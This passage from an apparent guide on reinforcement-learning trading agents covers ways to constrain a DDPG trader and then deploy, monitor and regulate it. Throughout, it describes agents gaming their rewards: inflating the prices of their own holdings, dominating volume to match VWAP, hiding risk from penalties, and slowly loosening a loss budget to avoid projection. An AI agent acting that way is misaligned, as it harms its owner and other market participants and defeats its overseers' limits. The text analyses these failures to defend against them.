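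The other objection is that these markets are too simple, with one asset and a few kinds of trader, most of whom never adapt. Dou and colleagues call their study qualitative and a proof of concept. Goldstein is more confident about applying such results to real markets, because being in a laboratory may change how people behave but does not change how an algorithm does. This answers only half of the objection, since the other traders in a real market are different even if the algorithm is the same. Market data cannot settle the matter yet because, as Goldstein notes, they do not show which traders use which algorithms. Researchers therefore have no direct way to tell whether learning agents are already jointly moving prices in a real market.

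## Constraining the agent and repairing its reward

A developer can change a DDPG trader's reward, the objective that training maximises, the critic, or the portfolio that the agent sends to the market, depending on the failure.

| Where the remedy acts | Examples | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Penalties for risk, turnover or market impact | Known kinds of reward hacking, if the penalty is large enough | Risks that the penalty does not measure |
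| Objective | A constraint with an adjustable multiplier, a limit on the worst losses | Too many breaches on average | Breaches on particular days |
| Critic | Pessimistic estimates, staying near a trusted policy | Critic exploitation and some reward hacking | Luck that affects all the data, faults in the trusted policy |
| Action | Caps, projection onto permitted portfolios | Any portfolio that breaks a written rule | Bad portfolios that obey the rules |

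### Putting a price on risk and trading

The simplest repair subtracts penalties from the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda_1 \hat\sigma_t^2 - \lambda_2 \sum_i |\Delta w_{i,t}| - I_t.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_t^2$ is the portfolio's estimated variance, the sum is its turnover and $I_t$ is the estimated cost of market impact. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) charges for turnover and can add a risk penalty based on recent returns. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) penalises turnover and correlation with a benchmark, so that profits depend less on the market's direction.

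Even a well-chosen penalty can fail if the critic makes an error, because the agent will accept the penalty whenever the unwanted behaviour seems to earn more. Suppose the owner wants at most 60% of the account in one stock, and the reward is reduced by 0.02% for each day above that limit. If the stock beats cash by 0.03% a day, going from 60% to 100% adds only 0.012%, so the agent complies. If the critic overestimates the stock's advantage as 0.06%, the move seems to add 0.024%, and the agent breaks the limit every day.

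An agent can also shift its risk to where the penalty does not measure it. To avoid a penalty on correlation with the market, it could bet on the market for half the days and against it for the other half. Its correlation over the whole period would be close to zero, although it was fully exposed every day. *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) penalises turnover only when it is above or below a chosen band. A model with no good trades could then make pointless trades to avoid the penalty for low turnover.

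Penalties can also suppress good trades. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes that a penalty on squared trade sizes is mathematically the same as assuming a higher trading cost. If the penalty is too large, the agent will pass up trades that would have been worth their actual cost, including sales that would have reduced its risk.

The charge for market impact has to grow with the size of the order. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* warns that agents trained with negligible or fixed costs can learn behaviour that fails in real execution. One alternative it offers is a square-root law, where the cost per dollar traded grows with the square root of the order's share of market volume. For a stock with daily volatility of 2% and a coefficient of one, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs about 0.2% of its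 value, and one for 4% costs about 0.4%.

Such a charge makes large orders less attractive, but it may not cancel the paper gain from pushing up the price of shares the agent already owns. In the earlier example, an agent with 10,000 shares bought 1,000 more and recorded a gain of $5,250. A more direct repair is to value all 11,000 shares at $100, which is what the price would have been without the agent's order. The reward then becomes −$250, the amount the agent overpaid. A simulator can calculate the price without the order exactly, but in a live market the developer has to estimate it.

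### A constraint with an adjustable multiplier

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the reward and the unwanted behaviour separate. The agent maximises expected reward $J_r$ while keeping an expected cost $J_c$, such as the share of days on which it breaks a rule, within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The usual method turns this into a single objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, and adjusts the multiplier during training:

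$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

Suppose the budget allows breaches on 5% of days, the agent breaches on 15%, $\lambda$ is 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 2. The multiplier $\lambda$ then rises to 1.2, which penalizes breaches more heavily in the next round. It falls once the agent is under budget. The developer sets the breach budget, and training finds the penalty that meets it. In DDPG, this would require a second critic to estimate the future cost $Q_c$, and the actor would follow the slope of $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$.

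The multiplier reacts late, so it can overshoot and make training unstable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, and adds a quadratic penalty for violations to stabilize training.

Even when training succeeds, the constraint limits only the average breach rate. A budget of 5% allows about 13 breaches a year, and the agent could use them all during one crash. *Off-Policy Optimization of Portfolio Allocation Policies under Constraints* (2020) also averages across policies, since its final policy is an average of all those found during training. An equal mix of a policy that never breaks the rule and one that breaks it on 10% of days meets a 5% budget, even though the second policy alone exceeds it. The actor can also exploit errors in the cost critic by choosing portfolios whose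 cost the critic underestimates.

### Four ways to follow an investment mandate

An institution's mandate usually applies every day, and a good return does not excuse a breach. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often agents broke a six-rule mandate. The rules limited concentration and set minimum or maximum shares for equities, bonds and commodities. The thresholds depended on whether a statistical model classed the market as bull, bear or crisis. Equities could make up to 80% of the portfolio in a bull market but only 30% in a crisis.

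The agents used PPO to divide an account among ten exchange-traded funds. They trained on data from 2005 to 2020 and faced a test from January 2021 to May 2026, without trading costs. One group had no limits and another lost reward for each violation. A third group had an extra term in its training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - \lambda \log \hat P(\text{safe}),$$

where $\hat P(\text{safe})$ is a smoothed estimate of the probability that the agent's portfolio satisfies every rule. The rules are known functions of the portfolio weights, so the developer can calculate how each weight affects this probability. The correction therefore reaches the actor directly, without passing through the critic's noisy estimates. The last strategy involved no learning. It took equal weights and moved them into the permitted range for the current market class.

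| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| PPO, reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| PPO, safety term in the loss | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
| Equal weights, moved into range | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 21.1% |
| Equal weights, unchanged | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 20.2% |

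The safety term worked much better than the reward penalty, but tuning may explain part of the gap, because Yıldız and colleagues report results for the safety term at six strengths and the penalty at only one. The remaining breaches came disproportionately in crises, when the limits matter most. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to delays in detecting that the market had changed.

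They also attribute the lower returns to a conservative mandate in a period that favoured equities. The mandate cannot fully explain them, because the strategy without learning followed it every day and earned 58.1%. Some of the shortfall must come from what the agent learned, or failed to learn, about choosing among permitted portfolios.

Agents trained with the safety term also learned to follow the rules without adapting to the market. When Yıldız and colleagues loosened the rules so that the permitted ranges for the three market classes overlapped, the agents settled on a portfolio that was allowed in all three. With the most overlap, they never broke a rule, but they reallocated only 7% as much as usual between market classes. An owner who wanted the agent to reduce risk in a crisis would see perfect compliance but almost no reaction. Yıldız and colleagues recommend checking for this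 overlap before training.

### Limits on the worst losses

Many risk limits use *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given probability, such as 5%. VaR ignores how large the losses beyond that point are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss $\ell$ and a worst share $p$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_p = \min_v \left\{ v + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - v,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

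Take the earlier strategy that gains 1% in most months but has a 2% chance of losing 60%. Its 5% VaR shows a gain of 1%, because the disaster is rarer than 5%. The worst 5% of months contain the 2% disaster and another 3% of ordinary months, so its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 60\% - 0.03 \times 1\%}{0.05} = 23.4\%.$$

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) showed that an optimiser under a VaR limit insures itself against moderate losses but leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, because they cost the most to insure. When a large loss comes, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. With a limit on expected losses instead, losses were smaller than without any limit.

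CVaR is still a weak limit for a trader who hardly cares about extreme losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argue that neither VaR nor CVaR restrains such a trader, but that a limit based on a utility function with a stronger aversion to losses can. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the problem to CVaR growing in proportion to the position. If a trade costs nothing, has a chance of profit and shows no measured risk, the trader can make it as large as they like without breaching the limit. An agent that borrows may resemble this trader if its training episode ends when the account reaches zero, because further losses do not reduce its reward.

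Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, found that a risk limit enforced throughout the trading period can restrain a trader when a limit on the final result would not, because it caps the position. Suppose a $10,000 account may have a one-day VaR of at most $200 at the 1% level, the stock has a volatility of 20% and an expected excess return of 6% a year, and the interest rate is zero. Their formula then gives a largest position of about $6,880. Such a cap would also stop an agent from buying more and more shares as the price falls, as Lo's second fund did.

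However, the cap depends on measured volatility. If volatility halves during a calm period, the cap rises to about $13,900, more than the whole account, and the agent may hold its largest position just before a shock. Armstrong and colleagues also argue that a trader with access to options can get around an expected-shortfall limit even if someone checks it continuously.

Developers who train an agent on CVaR must decide whether to apply it to each day's result or to the final result. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts each period's CVaR from the reward and notes that this differs from the CVaR of the total loss. An agent can lose 18% of the account by losing 1% a day for 20 days, though no single day is bad by most standards. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) limits the CVaR of the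 final result and adjusts a multiplier until the limit holds. In its simulations, the constraint mainly changed the worst outcomes rather than shrinking gains and losses alike, so it may reduce returns less than a general cut in position size would.

Both approaches need a good estimate of rare losses. In 1,500 days of data, the worst 1% is only 15 days.

### Making the critic pessimistic

The remedies so far change what the agent is trying to achieve. A pessimistic critic changes how it judges actions that it knows little about. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two approaches: subtracting a term for uncertainty from the value estimate, or using a lower bound on the value. TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates. With a larger ensemble, a developer could use

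$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_j\, Q_j(s,a) - k\;\text{sd}_j\, Q_j(s,a).$$

Suppose five critics give a stock weight of 0.9 a mean value of 0.060 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and a weight of 0.6 a mean value of 0.052 with a standard deviation of 0.003. An agent that compares only the means would choose 0.9. With $k = 1$, subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives cautious values of 0.048 and 0.049, so the agent chooses 0.6.

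*Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) instead penalises high estimates for actions that are rare in the data. In the simplified form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the critic minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual squared error and $\nu$ is a broad distribution of possible actions. The added term lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of actions in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that CQL does not guarantee a low estimate for every single action. Its pessimism applies to the value of the policy as a whole, so some portfolios can remain overrated.

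These methods address critic exploitation only where the critics disagree or the data are sparse. If a trading agent has tried every portfolio weight on the same 1,500 days, few actions are rare enough for CQL to penalise, and all the critics in a larger ensemble fit the same chance returns, just as TD3's two critics do.

Too much pessimism also lowers returns, because the agent moves towards cash or whatever positions are most common in its data. Even an accurate critic will guide the actor towards reward hacking if the reward is flawed.

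### Staying near a trusted policy

Proxies in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense correlate with the true reward under a base policy, but may stop doing so once the agent behaves very differently. This suggests keeping the agent close to that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in true reward. With improvements $\Delta$ measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, and a correlation of $r$,

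$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does.

Suppose the base policy holds 60% in a stock on average and varies the weight at random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The stock's expected return is constant. The proxy is portfolio return, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the owner's true reward.

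| New average weight | Proxy improvement | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1.7 | At least +0.48 |
| 80% | 2 | 53.6 | At least −1.32 |

The smaller move is certain to help the owner. The larger one earns twice as much extra proxy reward but might make the owner worse off. Laidlaw and colleagues discourage such moves by maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The weaker the correlation, the larger $\lambda$ needs to be.

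Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings, none of them financial. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent trained on it without restraint had a true reward of −599 thousand, compared with −72.6 thousand for the base policy and −47.6 thousand for an agent with the $\chi^2$ penalty. In a pandemic simulation, the best of their penalties raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward reached −2.7. Staying close to a trusted policy can therefore mean giving up most of the possible improvement. They also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and a developer usually cannot measure it.

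Penalising differences in individual actions worked less well than penalising differences in the states and actions that the agent reached. With insulin, slightly smaller doses eventually led to very different glucose levels. Similarly, an agent that chooses trades could buy 1% of the account's value more stock each day than the trusted policy. Each action would look similar, but after 30 days the agent would hold 30 percentage points more stock. The two penalties are much more alike for an agent that sets portfolio weights directly and does not move prices.

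DDPG also needs an adjustment, because its actor always chooses one exact weight and the theorem requires the base policy to choose that weight with positive probability. A developer could keep some randomness in the actor or penalise the squared distance between its portfolio and the base policy's, but the theorem doesn't cover the squared-distance penalty. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* uses a related penalty to keep its policy near targets that are close to the current holdings, which also reduces turnover.

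An agent constrained to stay near a trusted policy also has that policy's faults. For example, one that stays near a mix of 60% stocks and 40% cash will lose about as much as that mix in a crash.

### Caps and projections

A developer can instead leave training unchanged and check each portfolio before the agent trades. The simplest checks are hard caps, such as no borrowing, at most 20% in one stock, and no order above 1% of a stock's daily volume. An order cap limits market impact, but an agent can still build a large position over many days. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market, small purchases made manipulation profitable, and the cap would have blocked only the large sale at the end.

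When a proposed portfolio breaks a rule, a *projection* replaces it with the closest permitted one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added such a layer to DDPG and derived a simple formula for it. For portfolio weights $w$ and a linear rule $g \cdot w \le C$, the formula becomes

$$w^* = w - \lambda h, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g\cdot w - C}{h \cdot h}\right),$$

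where $h$ is $g$ minus its own average, so that the weights still add up to one.

Suppose the agent proposes 70% in stock A, 20% in stock B and 10% in cash. The owner's crash scenario has A falling 40% and B falling 20%, and the owner allows a loss of at most 25% in that scenario. The proposal would lose

$$0.7 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 32\%,$$

which is 7 points too much. Here $g = (0.4,\, 0.2,\, 0)$, its average is 0.2 and $h = (0.2,\, 0,\, -0.2)$, so $\lambda = 0.07/0.08 = 0.875$. The projected portfolio is

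$$w^* = (0.7 - 0.175,\;\; 0.2,\;\; 0.1 + 0.175) = (0.525,\;\; 0.2,\;\; 0.275).$$

In a $10,000 account, the layer moves $1,750 from stock A to cash, and the scenario loss is now exactly 25%. (If the formula produced a negative weight or broke another rule, the developer would need a general solver.)

Dalal and colleagues compared their layer with a reward penalty in four physics tasks, such as steering a spaceship between walls. With the layer, DDPG never broke a limit in any of ten training runs per task. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every setting they tried. The layer also sped up learning because the agent no longer kept crashing. But the layer relied on predictable physics and a safety margin around each wall. A cap on portfolio weights needs no prediction because the agent chooses the weights. But no projection can guarantee that tomorrow's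 loss will stay below a limit while the agent holds risky assets.

The choice of projection can affect returns. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) trained a portfolio network with a cap on each asset. Its own method achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 after costs, compared with 0.60 for another method that also enforced the caps exactly.

In *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026) measured the cost of projecting a trading agent's portfolios. Their PPO agent traded nine US sector funds from 2019 to 2023 and paid 0.1% on each trade. A language model rated the risks in each day's news, and a formula used those ratings to estimate the worst plausible loss for the proposed portfolio. If that loss exceeded the day's budget, a solver replaced the portfolio with the closest permitted one.

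| Version | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Days over the loss budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 12.7% | 1.13 | 4.05% |
| Projection every day | 10.9% | 1.04 | 0% |
| Projection only after a breach | 11.7% | 1.09 | 0% |

Projecting only when necessary cost one percentage point of return a year, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What a limit outside the agent guarantees

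A penalty works only if the agent learns to avoid it, which requires enough violations in training, an accurate critic and live markets that resemble the training data. A cap applied to the actor's output needs none of these. It limits a proposed 90% position in one stock in the same way whether the actor is hacking its reward, exploiting its critic or reacting to prices it has never seen. The cap's few lines of code are also easier to test than a neural network, which no developer can try on every possible market. By comparison, Shihab and colleagues reduced the frequency of reward hacking by at most 54.6% in controlled tests outside finance, and performance fell by 9.1%.

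The guarantee is that the agent will follow the rule, but the rule may be a poor measure of what the owner wants. In Zarei and colleagues' test, an equal-weight portfolio never exceeded the loss budget and still had a drawdown of 37%. In the projection example, the agent could put the whole account in stock B, because the scenario loss would be only 20%. The account would then lose half its value if B fell by half. Laidlaw and colleagues note more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

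The rule's inputs can also be wrong. In Yıldız and colleagues' experiment, the strategy with no breaches followed the limits for the market class that their model had detected. If the model detected a crisis three days late, the strategy would have followed the wrong limits for those days without any breach being recorded.

Some constraints give the agent a looser limit the day after it holds a riskier portfolio. Zarei and colleagues never set the loss budget below 1.03 times the estimated loss of the previous day's portfolio, so that a sudden change in the news would not force a large sale. If the news did not change, an agent could raise its estimated loss by 3% a day and double it in 24 days without triggering a projection. This may explain why their system corrected 21.1% of proposals even though the agent without projection exceeded the budget on only 4.05% of days. Their system also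 widens the budget by up to a factor of two if the solver finds no permitted portfolio.

Even a fixed cap holds only at the moment of trading. An agent with 50% of its portfolio in a stock will have 54.5% in it after the stock rises by 20%, if its other holdings keep their value and it doesn't sell. And if maximising the reward requires more risk than the owner allows, the agent will stay at the cap permanently, even if the owner meant the cap for emergencies. The owner should therefore set each cap at a level they would accept every day.

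Yıldız and colleagues recommend using both kinds of remedy, with an outside limit as the final check on an agent that has already learned most of the rules. An agent trained without the rules keeps proposing forbidden portfolios, so the projection determines much of what the account holds. The frequency and size of the corrections are therefore worth recording.

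## Putting the agent into a live market and supervising it

Banks use reinforcement learning to carry out orders, but few firms seem to let it choose what to buy. An owner who wants to give a DDPG agent a real portfolio therefore has few examples to follow. A cautious owner would raise the agent's limits in small steps and give someone else the power to stop it.

### What firms have deployed

In 2017, JPMorgan introduced LOXM in its European business to carry out clients' share orders. The program decides how to split an order and when to trade each part, using what it learned from past and simulated trades. Royal Bank of Canada launched a similar system, Aiden, in 2020. It uses deep reinforcement learning, and its first version aimed to match the *volume-weighted average price* (VWAP), the average price of all trades in a stock, with larger trades counting for more. With both systems, someone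 else decides what to buy. Neither bank appears to have named DDPG as its algorithm, and no large fund manager appears to have disclosed a DDPG agent that sets the weights of a live portfolio.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to trade execution than to portfolio choice. An execution agent gets results from many orders a day, and its own orders affect the prices it pays, so its critic has useful feedback to learn from. An article from the CFA Institute describes an agent that beat a fixed schedule of equal trades in about two-thirds of simulations, with an average improvement of about 0.2%. However, simulated prices may not respond to orders as real prices do.

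An execution agent can also hack its reward. Suppose its purchases make up a share $f$ of all trading while it works on an order. It pays $p_a$ on average and everyone else pays $p_o$. Its cost relative to VWAP is then

$$p_a - \text{VWAP} = (1-f)(p_a - p_o).$$

If the agent pays 1% more than everyone else, it misses VWAP by 0.9% when it accounts for a tenth of the volume, but by only 0.1% when it accounts for nine tenths. An agent rewarded for matching VWAP could therefore improve its score by dominating a quiet market, even as the client pays more. A cap on the agent's share of volume would prevent this.

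Most trading firms give AI even less freedom. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, found that firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger systems. For example, a network might forecast trading volume and pass the forecast to an ordinary execution program. Limits on prices, order sizes and positions are kept outside the AI, and human traders can intervene. The review draws on discussions with the board's own members, who have an interest in presenting their systems as well controlled.

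A survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also found that few firms give AI agents broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Citing the *Financial Times*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. That is compatible with JPMorgan's use of LOXM if "deciding" means choosing what to trade.

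Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves. "AI agent" now usually means a system built on a language model, so some firms may not have counted a DDPG trader as one.

There appears to be no public case of a live DDPG or similar trading agent hacking its reward. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few seem to be in use and firms have little reason to publish their failures. Owners might also fail to recognise reward hacking, because an agent that has learned the equivalent of selling insurance against crashes looks skilled until a crash happens.

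### From shadow trading to real money

Once an agent has passed its tests on past prices, it can start *shadow trading*, in which it receives live data and produces orders that the developer doesn't send to the market. Each night, the developer replays the recorded data through the actor. The resulting portfolio weights should match the ones the actor produced during the day. If they don't, the live inputs differed from the recorded ones, perhaps because a data supplier corrected a price after the close. A backtest can't reveal this fault because it uses only the corrected price.

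Shadow trading cannot show whether anyone would have filled the agent's orders. It also cannot measure the agent's skill, because that takes years. A few weeks of shadow trading without an operational fault are probably enough before moving on.

The agent should start with an amount of real money that the owner can afford to lose completely. If the owner has $1 million and a drawdown limit of 15%, losing an entire $50,000 trial account would use up a third of that limit. The main purpose of the trial is to measure trading costs, which can be measured much sooner than skill. Suppose the simulator assumed an average cost of 0.1% per order, and real costs vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.5%. After 400 orders, which take eight weeks at ten orders a day, the standard error of the average is 0.025%, so the owner would almost certainly notice if the true average were 0.2%.

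Trading costs measured on small orders are too low for large ones. Under the square-root law for market impact, an order four times as large costs twice as much per dollar traded. The owner could quadruple the account at each stage, from $50,000 to $200,000 and then $800,000, and predict the new cost each time. If impact costs 0.05% at the first stage, it should cost about 0.1% at the second and 0.2% at the third. If the measured cost is much higher than predicted, the owner has reason to go back a stage.

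A clean record at $50,000 also doesn't rule out every kind of reward hacking at $800,000, because the agent gains from pushing up the price of its own holdings only when its orders are large enough to move the price.

### Freezing the agent

Exploration noise is expensive in a live account. If the one-stock agent adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weight every day, the noise alone changes the weight by an average of 0.113 a day. At a trading cost of 0.1%, that comes to about 2.8% of the account a year, or $28,000 for an account of $1 million. The resulting information would come far too late to be useful, because in the earlier example with the same amount of noise, the critic needed more than 600 years of daily returns to learn whether a higher weight was better.

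Turning off the noise does not solve the problem if the agent keeps learning. The new data then contain only the weight the actor chose in each state, so the critic learns almost nothing about other weights. But each update still changes the critic's slope, which the actor follows.

Hall warns that networks that keep learning can adjust too aggressively to new information and overwrite what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A trading agent could unlearn cautious trading during a long calm period. Keeping data from past crashes in the replay buffer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

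The simplest approach is to freeze the live agent's weights and retrain a copy offline, perhaps once a quarter. The copy is in effect a new agent, so it has to pass all the tests again before it replaces the old one.

Retraining brings another problem, because the recorded prices now include the effects of the agent's own orders. Suppose the agent buys a stock whenever a certain pattern appears, and its order makes up 2.25% of the day's volume. If the stock has a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law implies that the order raises the price by roughly 0.3%. After about 180 purchases, the average rise would be two standard errors above zero, even if the pattern had no predictive value.

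In a simulator without market impact, a copy trained on those prices would earn 0.3% each time it bought on the pattern. That is ten times the stock's daily advantage over cash in the earlier examples, so the copy would learn to buy more. Doubling the order would raise the real price by about 0.42%, and the next copy would find a stronger pattern.

To prevent this, the developer can log every order and subtract its estimated impact from the recorded prices before retraining. The estimate may be wrong, so the developer can also have the agent skip some trades at random. If the price rises after the pattern only when the agent trades, the agent is causing the rise.

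### What to monitor and when to stop

FMSB argues that as AI models grow more complex, firms will find it harder to explain their internal workings and should concentrate on monitoring their outputs. Hall is less willing to let managers rely on simple explanations, and holds them responsible for any difference between how a model behaves and a simplified account of it.

The owner of a DDPG agent could monitor the following measures. The thresholds are examples, and the owner should set the actual values before trading starts.

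| Measure | Possible problem | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | Any | Halt at 10% if the owner's limit is 15% |
| Reward compared with the owner's own measure | Reward hacking | Pause if the reward rises for a quarter while the owner's measure gets worse |
| Critic's estimates compared with later rewards | Critic exploitation | Pause if the average gap exceeds three standard errors |
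| Trading costs compared with the forecast | Simulator exploitation | Pause if costs are twice the forecast over 400 orders |
| Prices after the agent's purchases | The agent is pushing prices up | Pause if they regularly fall back |
| Corrections by the limits outside the agent | The agent keeps proposing forbidden portfolios | Review if corrections are twice as common as in testing |
| Live inputs | Faulty data or an unfamiliar market | Block new orders if data are late or far outside the training range |

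Adding alarms isn't always safer. If 20 independent measures each give a false alarm on 1% of days, at least one will go off on about 18% of days, and the person on duty may soon start to ignore the alarms.

The drawdown threshold needs to be well below the owner's limit. A fully invested account that is 10% below its peak will be 15% below after a further fall of 5.6%, which can happen overnight. The threshold limits losses whatever their cause, but it is a poor test of skill. If an agent's true Sharpe ratio dropped from 1 to 0, the new record would take about four years to fall two standard errors below the old level.

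Stopping the agent also requires a plan for what it already holds. A kill switch should cancel all open orders and block new ones immediately, but selling everything at once can be expensive. If the agent holds half a day's volume of a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, selling it within a day costs about 1.4%. Spreading the sale over ten days lowers the cost to about 0.45%, but the unsold shares could lose more than this saving in the meantime. The owner should choose between these plans in advance. It is best to give the switch to someone who did not build the agent and does not share in its profits, and to test it regularly.

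### Knight Capital's missing limit

A 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, shows how much a limit outside the trading program can matter. Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a now-abandoned function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running that function, which kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

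According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others, and eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

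Knight's failure was a software fault rather than reward hacking, because its program had no reward and learned nothing. The account receiving the trades had a $2 million limit on its total positions, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped that growth without anyone having to understand the fault, and it would do the same for a DDPG agent with a bad reward.

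### Rules that bind the operator

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the *market access rule*, which requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

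The European Union regulates the trading algorithm more directly. Its rules, RTS 6, apply to investment firms whose computers decide details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying it, and someone chosen by senior management must approve the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and trading venues, the size and number of orders, and the positions. Once the algorithm is live, the firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately.

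RTS 6 also requires testing and approval before any substantial update. A firm that retrained its agent every night would have to decide each time whether the new version was a substantial update. If the firm instead freezes the agent between quarterly retrainings, it can treat every new version as substantial.

Neither set of rules was written with reward hacking in mind, but the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, addresses the problem in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). The AFM states that firms remain fully accountable for self-learning models and wants them to have measures that stop a model from exploiting loopholes in its objectives or constraints. FMSB sees no clear need at present for separate rules on AI, because existing controls already limit the damage a model can do. That argument is strong for oversized orders and runaway losses but weaker for manipulation, since an agent can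 push up a closing price without breaking any limit on price, order size or position.

A private investor who connects a DDPG agent to a brokerage account mostly falls outside these rules. The broker still checks the agent's orders, but these checks protect the broker's capital and the market, and may not stop the investor from losing everything.

### When nobody chose the tactic

Laws against market manipulation also apply to private investors, but many of these laws, including the US ban on spoofing in futures markets, depend on intent. The main US ban on manipulating share prices through trading applies only when the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Under the general ban on securities fraud, most appeals courts also accept recklessness, meaning that the trader ignored an obvious risk.

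In past cases, investigators found evidence of intent in what people had said or written. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after the programmer testified that Coscia wanted software to place decoy orders. In 2014, the trading firm Athena Capital Research paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had used an algorithm to push closing prices in the last two seconds of the day. Staff had discussed the algorithm, code-named "Gravy", in emails.

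A DDPG agent that found the same tactic would leave no such messages. Its developer might have written only a reward for portfolio return and a simulator in which orders move prices. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. The developer could plausibly deny intent at first, but much less so after a monitoring system had flagged the pattern. An owner who then kept the agent running because it was profitable might be reckless, or might even have adopted the tactic. Prosecutors could also use the reward function as evidence if, for example, the developer knew that it gave the agent credit for higher closing prices and left it unchanged.

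European law relies less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act against an agent's misleading trades without proving that anyone meant to mislead, though criminal penalties generally still require intent.

US regulators can also avoid the question by charging a firm with poor controls or supervision, as the SEC did with Knight. This may be the more realistic legal risk for a firm that runs a learning agent. Such a firm has good reason to search its own records for manipulation, because failing to do so could itself be a violation.

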